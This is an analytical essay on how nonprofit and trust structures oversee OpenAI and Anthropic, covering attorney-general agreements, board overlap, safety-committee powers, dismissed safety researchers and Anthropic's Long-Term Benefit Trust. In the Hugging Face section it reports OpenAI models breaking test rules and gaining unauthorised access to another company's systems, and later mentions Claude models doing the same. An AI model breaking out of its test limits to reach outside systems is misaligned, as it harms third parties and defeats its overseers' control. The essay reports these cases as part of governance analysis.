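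If *C* were $1 trillion and OpenAI made $5 trillion, for example, the nonprofit would receive $4 trillion under the old structure and $1.3 trillion under the new one. If OpenAI made only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the old structure and $260 billion under the new one. The nonprofit has therefore given up a larger share of very large profits for a more dependable share of smaller ones. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the caps for outsiders to judge whether the exchange was fair.

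The Foundation's 26% stake was much larger than the one under discussion in January 2025, which press reports put at about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises a concern about this bonus because the Foundation's committee decides whether to hold back dangerous models, and the bonus gives the Foundation a reason to hurry.

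Critics also doubted that the Foundation would act independently, since all but one of its directors sat on the company's board. OpenAI didn't respond when CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). If the same people run both boards and care mostly about the company, they would have little reason to use the Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors, because they would be dismissing themselves. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a foundation, so it doesn't have to give away a minimum share of its assets each year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes.

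### The trouble with depending on an official

An attorney general may want things from a company that are unrelated to its mission. Bonta's statement listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the main concessions he had won, alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. The agreement opens with several clauses about jobs, tax revenue and OpenAI's love of the state. Voters may well care about this, but an official who wants a company to stay has a reason not to push it too hard. Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) reports that his decision followed "a heavy lobbying campaign".

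Critics who think Bonta settled for too little can't take over the case. They can keep writing to him, and he can still act, because the agreement depends on OpenAI having told him the truth and reserves his legal rights. Senior company staff must also be available to meet with his office every quarter, though a future attorney general with less interest in AI could attend those meetings and take no action.

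### The subpoenas

Outside critics needed time, money and the trust of insiders to make their case to the attorneys general. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The report appeared on 15 October, 12 days before the California agreement, so critics were answering OpenAI's lawyers while the attorneys general were still negotiating.

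One subpoena went to Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, a co-author of Not For Private Gain's November statement. In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi quotes his account of a sheriff's deputy arriving as Calvin and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI wanted all his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that OpenAI had asked about "every former employee we had spoken to" and what his group had said to them.

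Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's defence against Musk's lawsuit. According to The Decoder, he said Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and OpenAI wanted to find out whether critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

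Part of this explanation is reasonable. Musk was suing OpenAI while building a rival, and if he had secretly paid for a campaign against its restructuring, a court and the public would have wanted to know. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without asking for messages about a state transparency bill or for the names of former employees. Whatever OpenAI intended, a former employee thinking of talking to The Midas Project now had to consider that OpenAI might find out.

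### Musk's own lawsuit

Musk also tried to enforce OpenAI's mission, but without an attorney general's powers. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In the federal case he filed on 5 August 2024, he accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He asked for damages for OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman's removal from its board. He also asked the court to end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

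Musk had asked Bonta's office to make him a relator, a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission, but it refused in April 2025. He therefore had to rely on his own rights as a donor. OpenAI's lawyers answered that his donations had no conditions attached.

The trial lasted three weeks, and on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off for the first of his three claims was 5 August 2021, three years before he filed, according to The American Bazaar. The cut-offs for the others were in November 2021 and August 2022. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026).

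The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, so they never decided whether anyone had betrayed the charity. Musk insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen it and that "the only question is WHEN they did it". He said he would appeal.

Musk wanted to undo the for-profit company and remove its chief executive, so a win for him could have gone further than the attorneys general did. But he was complaining about changes that had begun years earlier and had to convince a court that he had sued in time. The attorneys general, Bonta and Jennings, had started asking questions before OpenAI carried out its plan, when it still needed their cooperation to collect SoftBank's money.

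## Nonprofit oversight of OpenAI since October 2025

Under the agreements with Bonta and Jennings, the OpenAI Foundation can choose and remove the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release. These powers protect the public only if the Foundation's directors are willing to use them against the company, and most of those directors also sit on the company's board.

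### The overlap between the boards

The Foundation has had 11 directors since September 2026. Nine of them also make up the board of OpenAI Group, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman in 2023. Removing him from the company's board would now take six, if it requires a majority of the Foundation's directors. Kolter and Christiano would then need the votes of at least four of the eight people who sit with Altman on both boards.

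Directors who sit on both boards at least know what the company is doing, whereas Helen Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Some directors also do business with OpenAI. In early September, before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. These ties seem to me a fairly small problem for safety decisions, because a bank loses little if OpenAI delays a model by two months and has its own reasons to want a safe one. Altman's ties are larger. He holds stakes worth more than $2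 billion in about nine companies that deal with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October.

### Who decides on a release

In practice Altman decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone he designates then makes the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene.

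How the committee intervenes is less clear. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for the committee to have "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, under a contract between the company and the Foundation. OpenAI must give the attorney general this contract but has not published it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company must wait for the committee's approval or may go ahead unless the committee objects. The second arrangement would be much weaker, because part-time directors may not hear about an action they would object to.

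The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He also said that it had delayed others by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter was under oath and had no obvious reason to invent the delays. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. They may even have come before the 2025 agreements. The committee had been independent of management since September 2024, when Kolter became its chair, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to hurt the company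 much.

The committee also seems to have few people to help it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. At the same trial, Taylor, the Foundation's chairman, described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", even though the Foundation's committee can halt a release.

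The Foundation can afford more staff for the SSC. According to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relays a New York Times report on a tax filing, the Foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than any other American charity. It gave away about $41 million that year. Twenty safety specialists at $1 million each would cost about half as much as those grants, or about 0.01% of the assets. The Foundation might not have to pay them, because the company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC is short of staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on more.

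### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models, they gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it had missed several warnings. In late May, one team noticed models breaking the rules of their tests. On 27 June, staff who looked into suspicious activity advised that stopping the test "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before July.

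The committee's best-known power would not have helped, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee may also oversee how OpenAI develops models, but it first has to learn that something is wrong. Leaders who handled an earlier outage caused by the same models did not understand what the other team had seen in May. Part-time directors were unlikely to find out unless someone told them.

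OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and would share more findings after its investigation. On 24 July, as AI executives demanded more detail, OpenAI promised to publish a technical report and said the SSC would oversee the review, according to Fortune (2026). The next day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A week later Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Altman about the security of the places where companies test their models.

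The report appeared on 26 August, along with an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. OpenAI had said before most of this criticism that it would publish more, so the criticism doesn't fully explain the report. But it certainly made the report harder for OpenAI to abandon, and it may have made it more detailed.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company cited the Hugging Face incident and signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the most dangerous level in the framework. It also paused some training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and on who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. Staff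 who receive the most serious kind of alert must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI said the pause had come at "significant cost", which suggests that its leaders were willing to lose time for safety. But a company without nonprofit oversight might well have paused too if Congress, its customers and a hacked business had all been demanding answers.

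On 26 August OpenAI also said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted the run two days later. The SSC exists to check decisions of this kind. It may have checked this one, but OpenAI's 26 August account doesn't mention it. The committee's only publicly known roles in the affair are receiving briefings and overseeing a review.

Officials outside the company have questioned it more closely. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the incident by early September, and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. California's investigation could matter more than most because his office already has the contract that describes the SSC's powers.

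### Why Christiano joined the board

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the SSC. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, until 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he warned of a real risk that people will catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

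Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that the official had joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a nonvoting observer at the company. The difference matters because the California agreement gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

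The deadline alone could explain why OpenAI appointed someone, but not why it chose Christiano. The deadline was binding and seven weeks away, and the Foundation's announcement links the appointment to commitments made during the attorneys general's reviews. But the agreement would have allowed almost anyone, and OpenAI could instead have taken an existing director off the company's board. The agreement's phrase "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) might have meant someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, but even *OpenAI Report Card*, which is not generous to OpenAI, accepts that a newcomer met the requirement.

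Campaigners had asked OpenAI only days earlier, in Not For Private Gain's September report, to name a second independent director "promptly". That request came too late to have been the cause, because a company can't normally find and vet a director in a few days, let alone one with a government job. The campaigners had been complaining about the overlap since November 2025, but criticism alone evidently wasn't enough, since OpenAI responded in July 2026 by appointing two bankers to both boards.

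The Hugging Face breach best explains why OpenAI chose a safety researcher. OpenAI admitted its part in the breach on 21 July, the same day it announced the two bankers. Seven weeks later it picked Christiano, who is known mainly for warning about the loss of control over AI. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the timing a "PR move". It may have been partly that, but Christiano has a vote on the Foundation's board whatever OpenAI's motive was. OpenAI may also have been talking to him since before July, in which case the breach had less to do with the choice.

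Critics may therefore have had more influence through the deadline than through anything they published in September. The former employees and nonprofits who wrote to Bonta and Jennings in 2025 wanted an independent Foundation, and the agreements made part of this mandatory by a set date. OpenAI could ignore a letter for ten months, but missing the deadline would have given an attorney general a reason to go to court.

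Christiano is staying in his government job, but because of his appointment he will keep out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models, so the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

### The campaigners' verdicts

Not For Private Gain's September report assesses 20 commitments from the 2025 agreements and declares none definitely breached. It rates OpenAI compliant with five and presumes compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing public suggests a breach. It rates three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four are partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

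The large number of presumptions may be the most useful finding, because it shows that a year after the agreements, even the lawyers who had studied them most closely could not find out whether OpenAI was keeping many of its promises. They asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on the mission, due about the end of October, when the SSC had delayed a model and who had told the committee about the incidents before July.

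Their argument about the mission-only rule is weaker. They take the Hugging Face incident as a sign that OpenAI may not have put safety first, but the OpenAI team that let the tests continue may have misjudged a warning without thinking about profit. The rule binds directors, and there is no evidence that any director took part in that decision.

Their claims about the Preparedness Framework are better supported. It was supposed to be reviewed at least once a year, but OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, and it still described the company as it was before the restructuring. It had no safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before it built such a model. When Astra appeared to reach that level, the company had to work them out as it went along. In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second, narrower document to comply with California's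 SB 53. The state can fine OpenAI for breaking the promises in that document, but some of OpenAI's stricter promises, such as stopping development at critical capability levels, appear only in the older framework.

*OpenAI Report Card* concludes more bluntly that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That description is fair, but the agreements never required more than two separate directors. If that number is too low, Bonta and Jennings deserve some of the blame. The report card is less careful about OpenAI's safety teams. Its summary suggests that the company dissolved four of them after the restructuring, but according to its own details, the closures took place over about two years.

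OpenAI has mostly answered the campaigners in announcements about other matters. When the Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" and credited the attorneys general with improving that governance. It did not mention the campaigners or the Hugging Face incident.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'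 firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The researchers gave their account on 8 October in a letter to the SSC and two other oversight groups (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI's complaint was that she had seen an executive's email. By her account, she had been given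 access for recruiting, had asked IT to end it, and had reported the problem within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to say who is right. The timing looks bad for the company, because two of the three had just helped investigate its most embarrassing failure. But that work also gave them an unusual amount of sensitive information that they could have mishandled. The letter also concedes that OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside investigators during the investigation, so Korbak could have acted in good faith and still done something his managers thought they had forbidden. OpenAI could settle much of this, without revealing anything personal about the three, by publishing the rules it says they broke.

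The Foundation took no visible part in the dispute. Its directors may have asked questions in private, and a charity's board would not normally discuss the firing of a subsidiary's staff in public. OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" matters, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC had any authority over these dismissals.

The committee still has a reason to care about them, because Kolter and Christiano depend on OpenAI's staff to report problems, as the missed warnings before July show. If other researchers conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking to directors or outside experts, the committee may hear less about the next problem. According to the letter, former colleagues were already afraid to speak, though it included no way to check this.

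They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but this has not happened. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models from inside the company. Altman had promised this kind of access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so the letter can't have been the original reason for it and at most made the promise more awkward to break.

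### Whether control would survive a listing

OpenAI said on 8 June that it had confidentially filed the first papers for a stock listing. It had not chosen a date and said the listing "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

Within days of OpenAI's IPO filing, 42 state attorneys general had begun investigating how the company treats its users, including children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). They don't need charity law to investigate this, so a listing would not affect their powers but would give OpenAI's investors more reason to worry about the outcome.

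As Bracy points out, the Foundation can sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board, because its right to appoint directors comes from OpenAI's Class N stock. The California agreement doesn't end this right if OpenAI goes public.

Selling shares would still weaken the Foundation in one way, by making it easier for other shareholders to remove a director it supports. They now need about 86% of the votes that the Foundation doesn't hold. That would fall to 74% if the Foundation kept 10% of the shares, and to 67% if it sold everything. Even then, they could remove only three of the current nine directors in any 12 months. They could remove a director for delaying a profitable model, but they couldn't choose the replacement.

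A sale might also make the Foundation more independent. Nearly all its wealth is now in OpenAI, so a safety decision that halved the share price would also nearly halve the money it has for curing diseases. If it sold its shares, the Foundation would be more like Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in their company. But selling $167 billion of assets without pushing down the price would take years, and meanwhile the Foundation would have a strong reason to keep investors happy.

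Investors may dislike a controlling charity that no longer shares their losses, and they could press it to give up the Class N stock. The Foundation's board is free to do so, and the decision would fall to 11 people, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company those investors own. Giving up the stock would probably count as a change of control, in which case California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice and could go to court in that time.

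## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board

Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Like the Foundation, the Trust chooses directors who should care about more than profit. But the Foundation owns more than a fifth of OpenAI, while the Trust owns a single Class T share that will never earn it any money.

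### A stockholder that cannot profit

Anthropic's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020. The next year they wrote an early version of the Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into their agreements with investors.

Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 as a response to externalities, the effects of a deal, good or bad, on people who never agreed to it. For example, someone harmed by a cyberattack that Claude helped plan never had a chance to bargain over the risk. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so even in a public benefit corporation, directors have the most reason to please stockholders. Anthropic therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes for directors but gains nothing when profits rise.

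Anthropic expected the trustees to involve themselves in rare decisions with extreme consequences, rather than in everyday business. One example is whether to test a new model carefully for catastrophic risks or rush to release it before competitors.

The fullest account of the Trust's legal form is *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post by Morley, a Yale law professor, and Berger and Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They designed and drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, so their post is more reliable on what the rules were in 2023 than on how well those rules would work.

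Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it has no named beneficiaries. Most private trusts do have them, such as the grandchildren of the person who set the trust up, and those beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The purpose of Anthropic's trust matches the company's. Trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic balances profit with the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty to balance several aims is weaker than OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission.

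The Trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, giving the Trust a majority within four years. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried design, and thought that a young company worked better with fewer people to consult. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust elects four.

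### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Those four could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. He would still be a director, because the founders' Class F share controls the vote for his seat.

If the trustees decide by simple majority, three people can replace most of the board of a company that expected to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed. No trustee had a seat on Anthropic's board in October 2026, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's corporate board. On paper, Anthropic's trustees are therefore in a better position than the foundation's directors to remove board members who have let them down.

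The Trust has a majority only when it fills its seats. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur and one of its directors, resigned in May 2026 after two years, and loops found his seat still vacant on 7 October. The board then had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders, so for more than four months the Trust's directors couldn't outvote the others. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months, Anthropic filed its first confidential papers for a listing and rewrote its certificate of incorporation. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by choosing a director. They may have been looking for a good one, but choosing directors is their main job, and they should probably have done it sooner.

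The company must also warn the Trust before it takes certain major actions. Two examples that loops gives from the certificate are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. A warning gives the trustees time to object and to ask their directors to vote against the plan.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources that are reasonably appropriate to their purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far greater than the benefit. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The trustees could presumably have asked for the internal records of those incidents, with customers' names removed. But this right helps only if the trustees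 know there is something to ask about, and since they work part-time, they may find out about a problem as late as OpenAI's part-time directors might.

These powers do not let the Trust run the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can block important decisions. That is true of some changes to the Trust's own position, such as converting its Class T stock into ordinary shares, which requires its consent. But neither the lawyers who designed the Trust nor loops describes a power for the trustees to veto a model. They would have to act through directors, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself.

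Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it could help someone make a biological weapon. They can call Amodei and the directors they elected. If those four directors agree with them, the board can order a delay that week. If the directors disagree, the trustees have to remove at least some of them, find replacements and get the new board to meet before Friday, though Kreps's seat alone stayed empty for over four months.

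Anthropic's board may not be asked whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an "explicit mandate" for the company to defer to its board on such a release. A board can normally overrule a chief executive on any decision, but only if it knows the decision is being made.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust controls most board seats. Anthropic therefore doesn't need a fully independent committee for nominations and governance, and it has used the exemption to give a seat on that committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister. The Trust's power was meant to make the board more independent of management, but it has let a senior manager onto a committee that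 would normally exclude her. The harm is probably small, because the Trust still elects its own four directors, but Anthropic could have declined the exemption.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, but don't need their approval.

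Three people joined the Trust in 2026 and three left, including Cuéllar, a former judge who did both:

| Change in 2026 | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|
| January: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson leave | 3 |
| July: Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August: Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October: Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Trust, is the only founding trustee still serving. The other three trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat remained empty, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

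Cuéllar's departure raises the hardest question about the trustees' independence. When the former California Supreme Court justice became a trustee in January, Anthropic (2026) announced that he would return to Stanford University in July. Instead, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August, working for managers he had been overseeing. There is no evidence that he was lenient with them. But a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at the company has a reason not to annoy its leaders, even if he owns none of its stock. Making trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce that worry.

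The trustees' backgrounds have moved away from AI safety, though less than it first appears. Of the first five, only Christiano was a technical specialist in AI safety. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research organisation. Shah and Bahl ran global health and development charities, and Robinson ran Effective Ventures US, which is part of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI safety, yet Anthropic's prospectus listed it first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have.

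The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems right, but it may matter less than it sounds. Bernanke has dealt with a crisis in which experts assured him that risks were under control, and Stubbs has run large scientific projects and advised the government on defence. Such people may be better than an AI researcher at telling when a confident executive is wrong, but they will still need someone to explain what a worrying test result means. If that person works for Anthropic, the trustees will depend on the company for their understanding of it.

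### How criticism could reach a trustee

Anthropic explained when Bernanke joined that trustees receive pay only for their time and service. Having no stake in the company protects them from investors who want faster releases, but also means that a customer boycott or a sell-off after a safety scandal would not hurt them financially.

The trustees do have reputations to protect. If Claude contributed to a disaster, journalists would ask what Bernanke had known about it, and that would be unpleasant for him regardless of the share price. Critics can also hold trustees to their stated duty by publishing evidence that Anthropic is neglecting its mission and asking what the Trust intends to do. Trustees serve one-year terms, so one who loses the confidence of the others can soon lose the seat.

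However, critics can't blame trustees for actions they don't know about, and most of the trustees' work is private. The change in membership may also have affected whose criticism matters to the trustees. An AI safety researcher could once have approached Christiano as a colleague, while Bernanke probably cares more about what economists and former officials think of him.

The public doesn't elect Anthropic's trustees, so a coalition of California charities could only write to them. Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI, do answer to voters, so the coalition had some hope of influencing Bonta.

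An attorney general's usual power to protect charitable assets may not extend to the Trust either, because the Delaware statute that Morley and colleagues cite covers trusts with noncharitable purposes. The 2023 agreement gave the power to enforce the Trust's purpose to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough of its stock for long enough.

Neither the company nor its long-standing stockholders are likely to sue the trustees on the public's behalf. The company acts through its board, so directors would have to sue the people who elect them, much as Meta's board would have to sue Zuckerberg. Stockholders have more freedom, but most would be more likely to complain that the trustees had lost them money than that the trustees had been too lenient with management. An investor who backed Anthropic because of its mission could be an exception. Someone harmed by Claude may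 be able to sue Anthropic for that harm, but could not use this rule to make the trustees do their job.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so outsiders can now at least study the rules. This disclosure, made under securities law, did more for transparency than three years of requests from people worried about AI.

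### What the Trust has done

The Trust's best-documented work is choosing directors. Shah credited it with appointing Kreps and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, who is now the lead independent director. According to loops, it also elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan, as the head of a drug company, knows a good deal about testing dangerous products before they are sold.

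Trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and Bernanke was to contribute to its economic research. Working with staff is a good way for overseers to learn what is happening inside a company, but it can also make them reluctant to embarrass people they like.

The Trust reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, cites the limited release as an example of Anthropic's own caution. Both accounts can be true, in which case the trustees supported a decision that management was already willing to make, and the episode doesn't show what would have happened if management had refused.

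The main objection to the Trust is that it has never visibly opposed Anthropic's management. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the Trust agreement was public, argues that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The Trust's board appointments don't answer this objection, because few investors would oppose appointing the co-founder of Netflix.

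Defenders can reply that good oversight often leaves no public trace. A chief executive who knows that trustees can replace most of the board may drop a reckless plan before anyone else hears about it, and trustees who win an argument in private have no reason to announce it. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that compares Anthropic with OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman, and with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which fell out with its owner, Unilever, over political activism. These two comparisons are the best known, partly because conflict brought the guardians of each company's mission to public attention.

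The reply is reasonable, but a Trust that did nothing could give the same one. Departing trustees offer a little evidence. Robinson said that Anthropic remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission", and he could have left without saying so. But he said it in the company's own announcement, which was unlikely to include a complaint.

The trustees could resolve some of the uncertainty about the Trust without revealing secrets. Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report every year, and the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust. In these commentaries, the trustees could state how many notices of major actions they had received, how often Anthropic had refused them information, and whether they had ever advised against a release that went ahead. The public learned more about how OpenAI's safety committee uses its power from Zico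 Kolter's brief testimony about delayed models than anyone outside Anthropic knows about how the Trust uses its own.

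## Who can overrule the Trust: Anthropic's founder share

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It allowed this because the design was an experiment. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained board seats, but Anthropic did not say how large it was.

The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected to this secrecy because trustees whom investors can easily overrule have good reason not to annoy them. Amazon and Google were the obvious worry, since both had put billions of dollars into Anthropic and sold access to its models, and so stood to gain from faster releases.

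Anthropic replied that neither company owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards the supermajority. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that used an AI model to check its entry, the supermajority was 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares. It then reportedly rose to 85%. Holders of slightly more than 25% of the eligible votes could therefore protect the Trust under the 75% threshold by withholding their votes, and slightly more than 15% would be enough under the 85% threshold.

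Another route needed majorities of both the founders and the preferred stock that investors held. It deserved as much attention as Amazon and Google did, because the founders run the company that the Trust is supposed to oversee.

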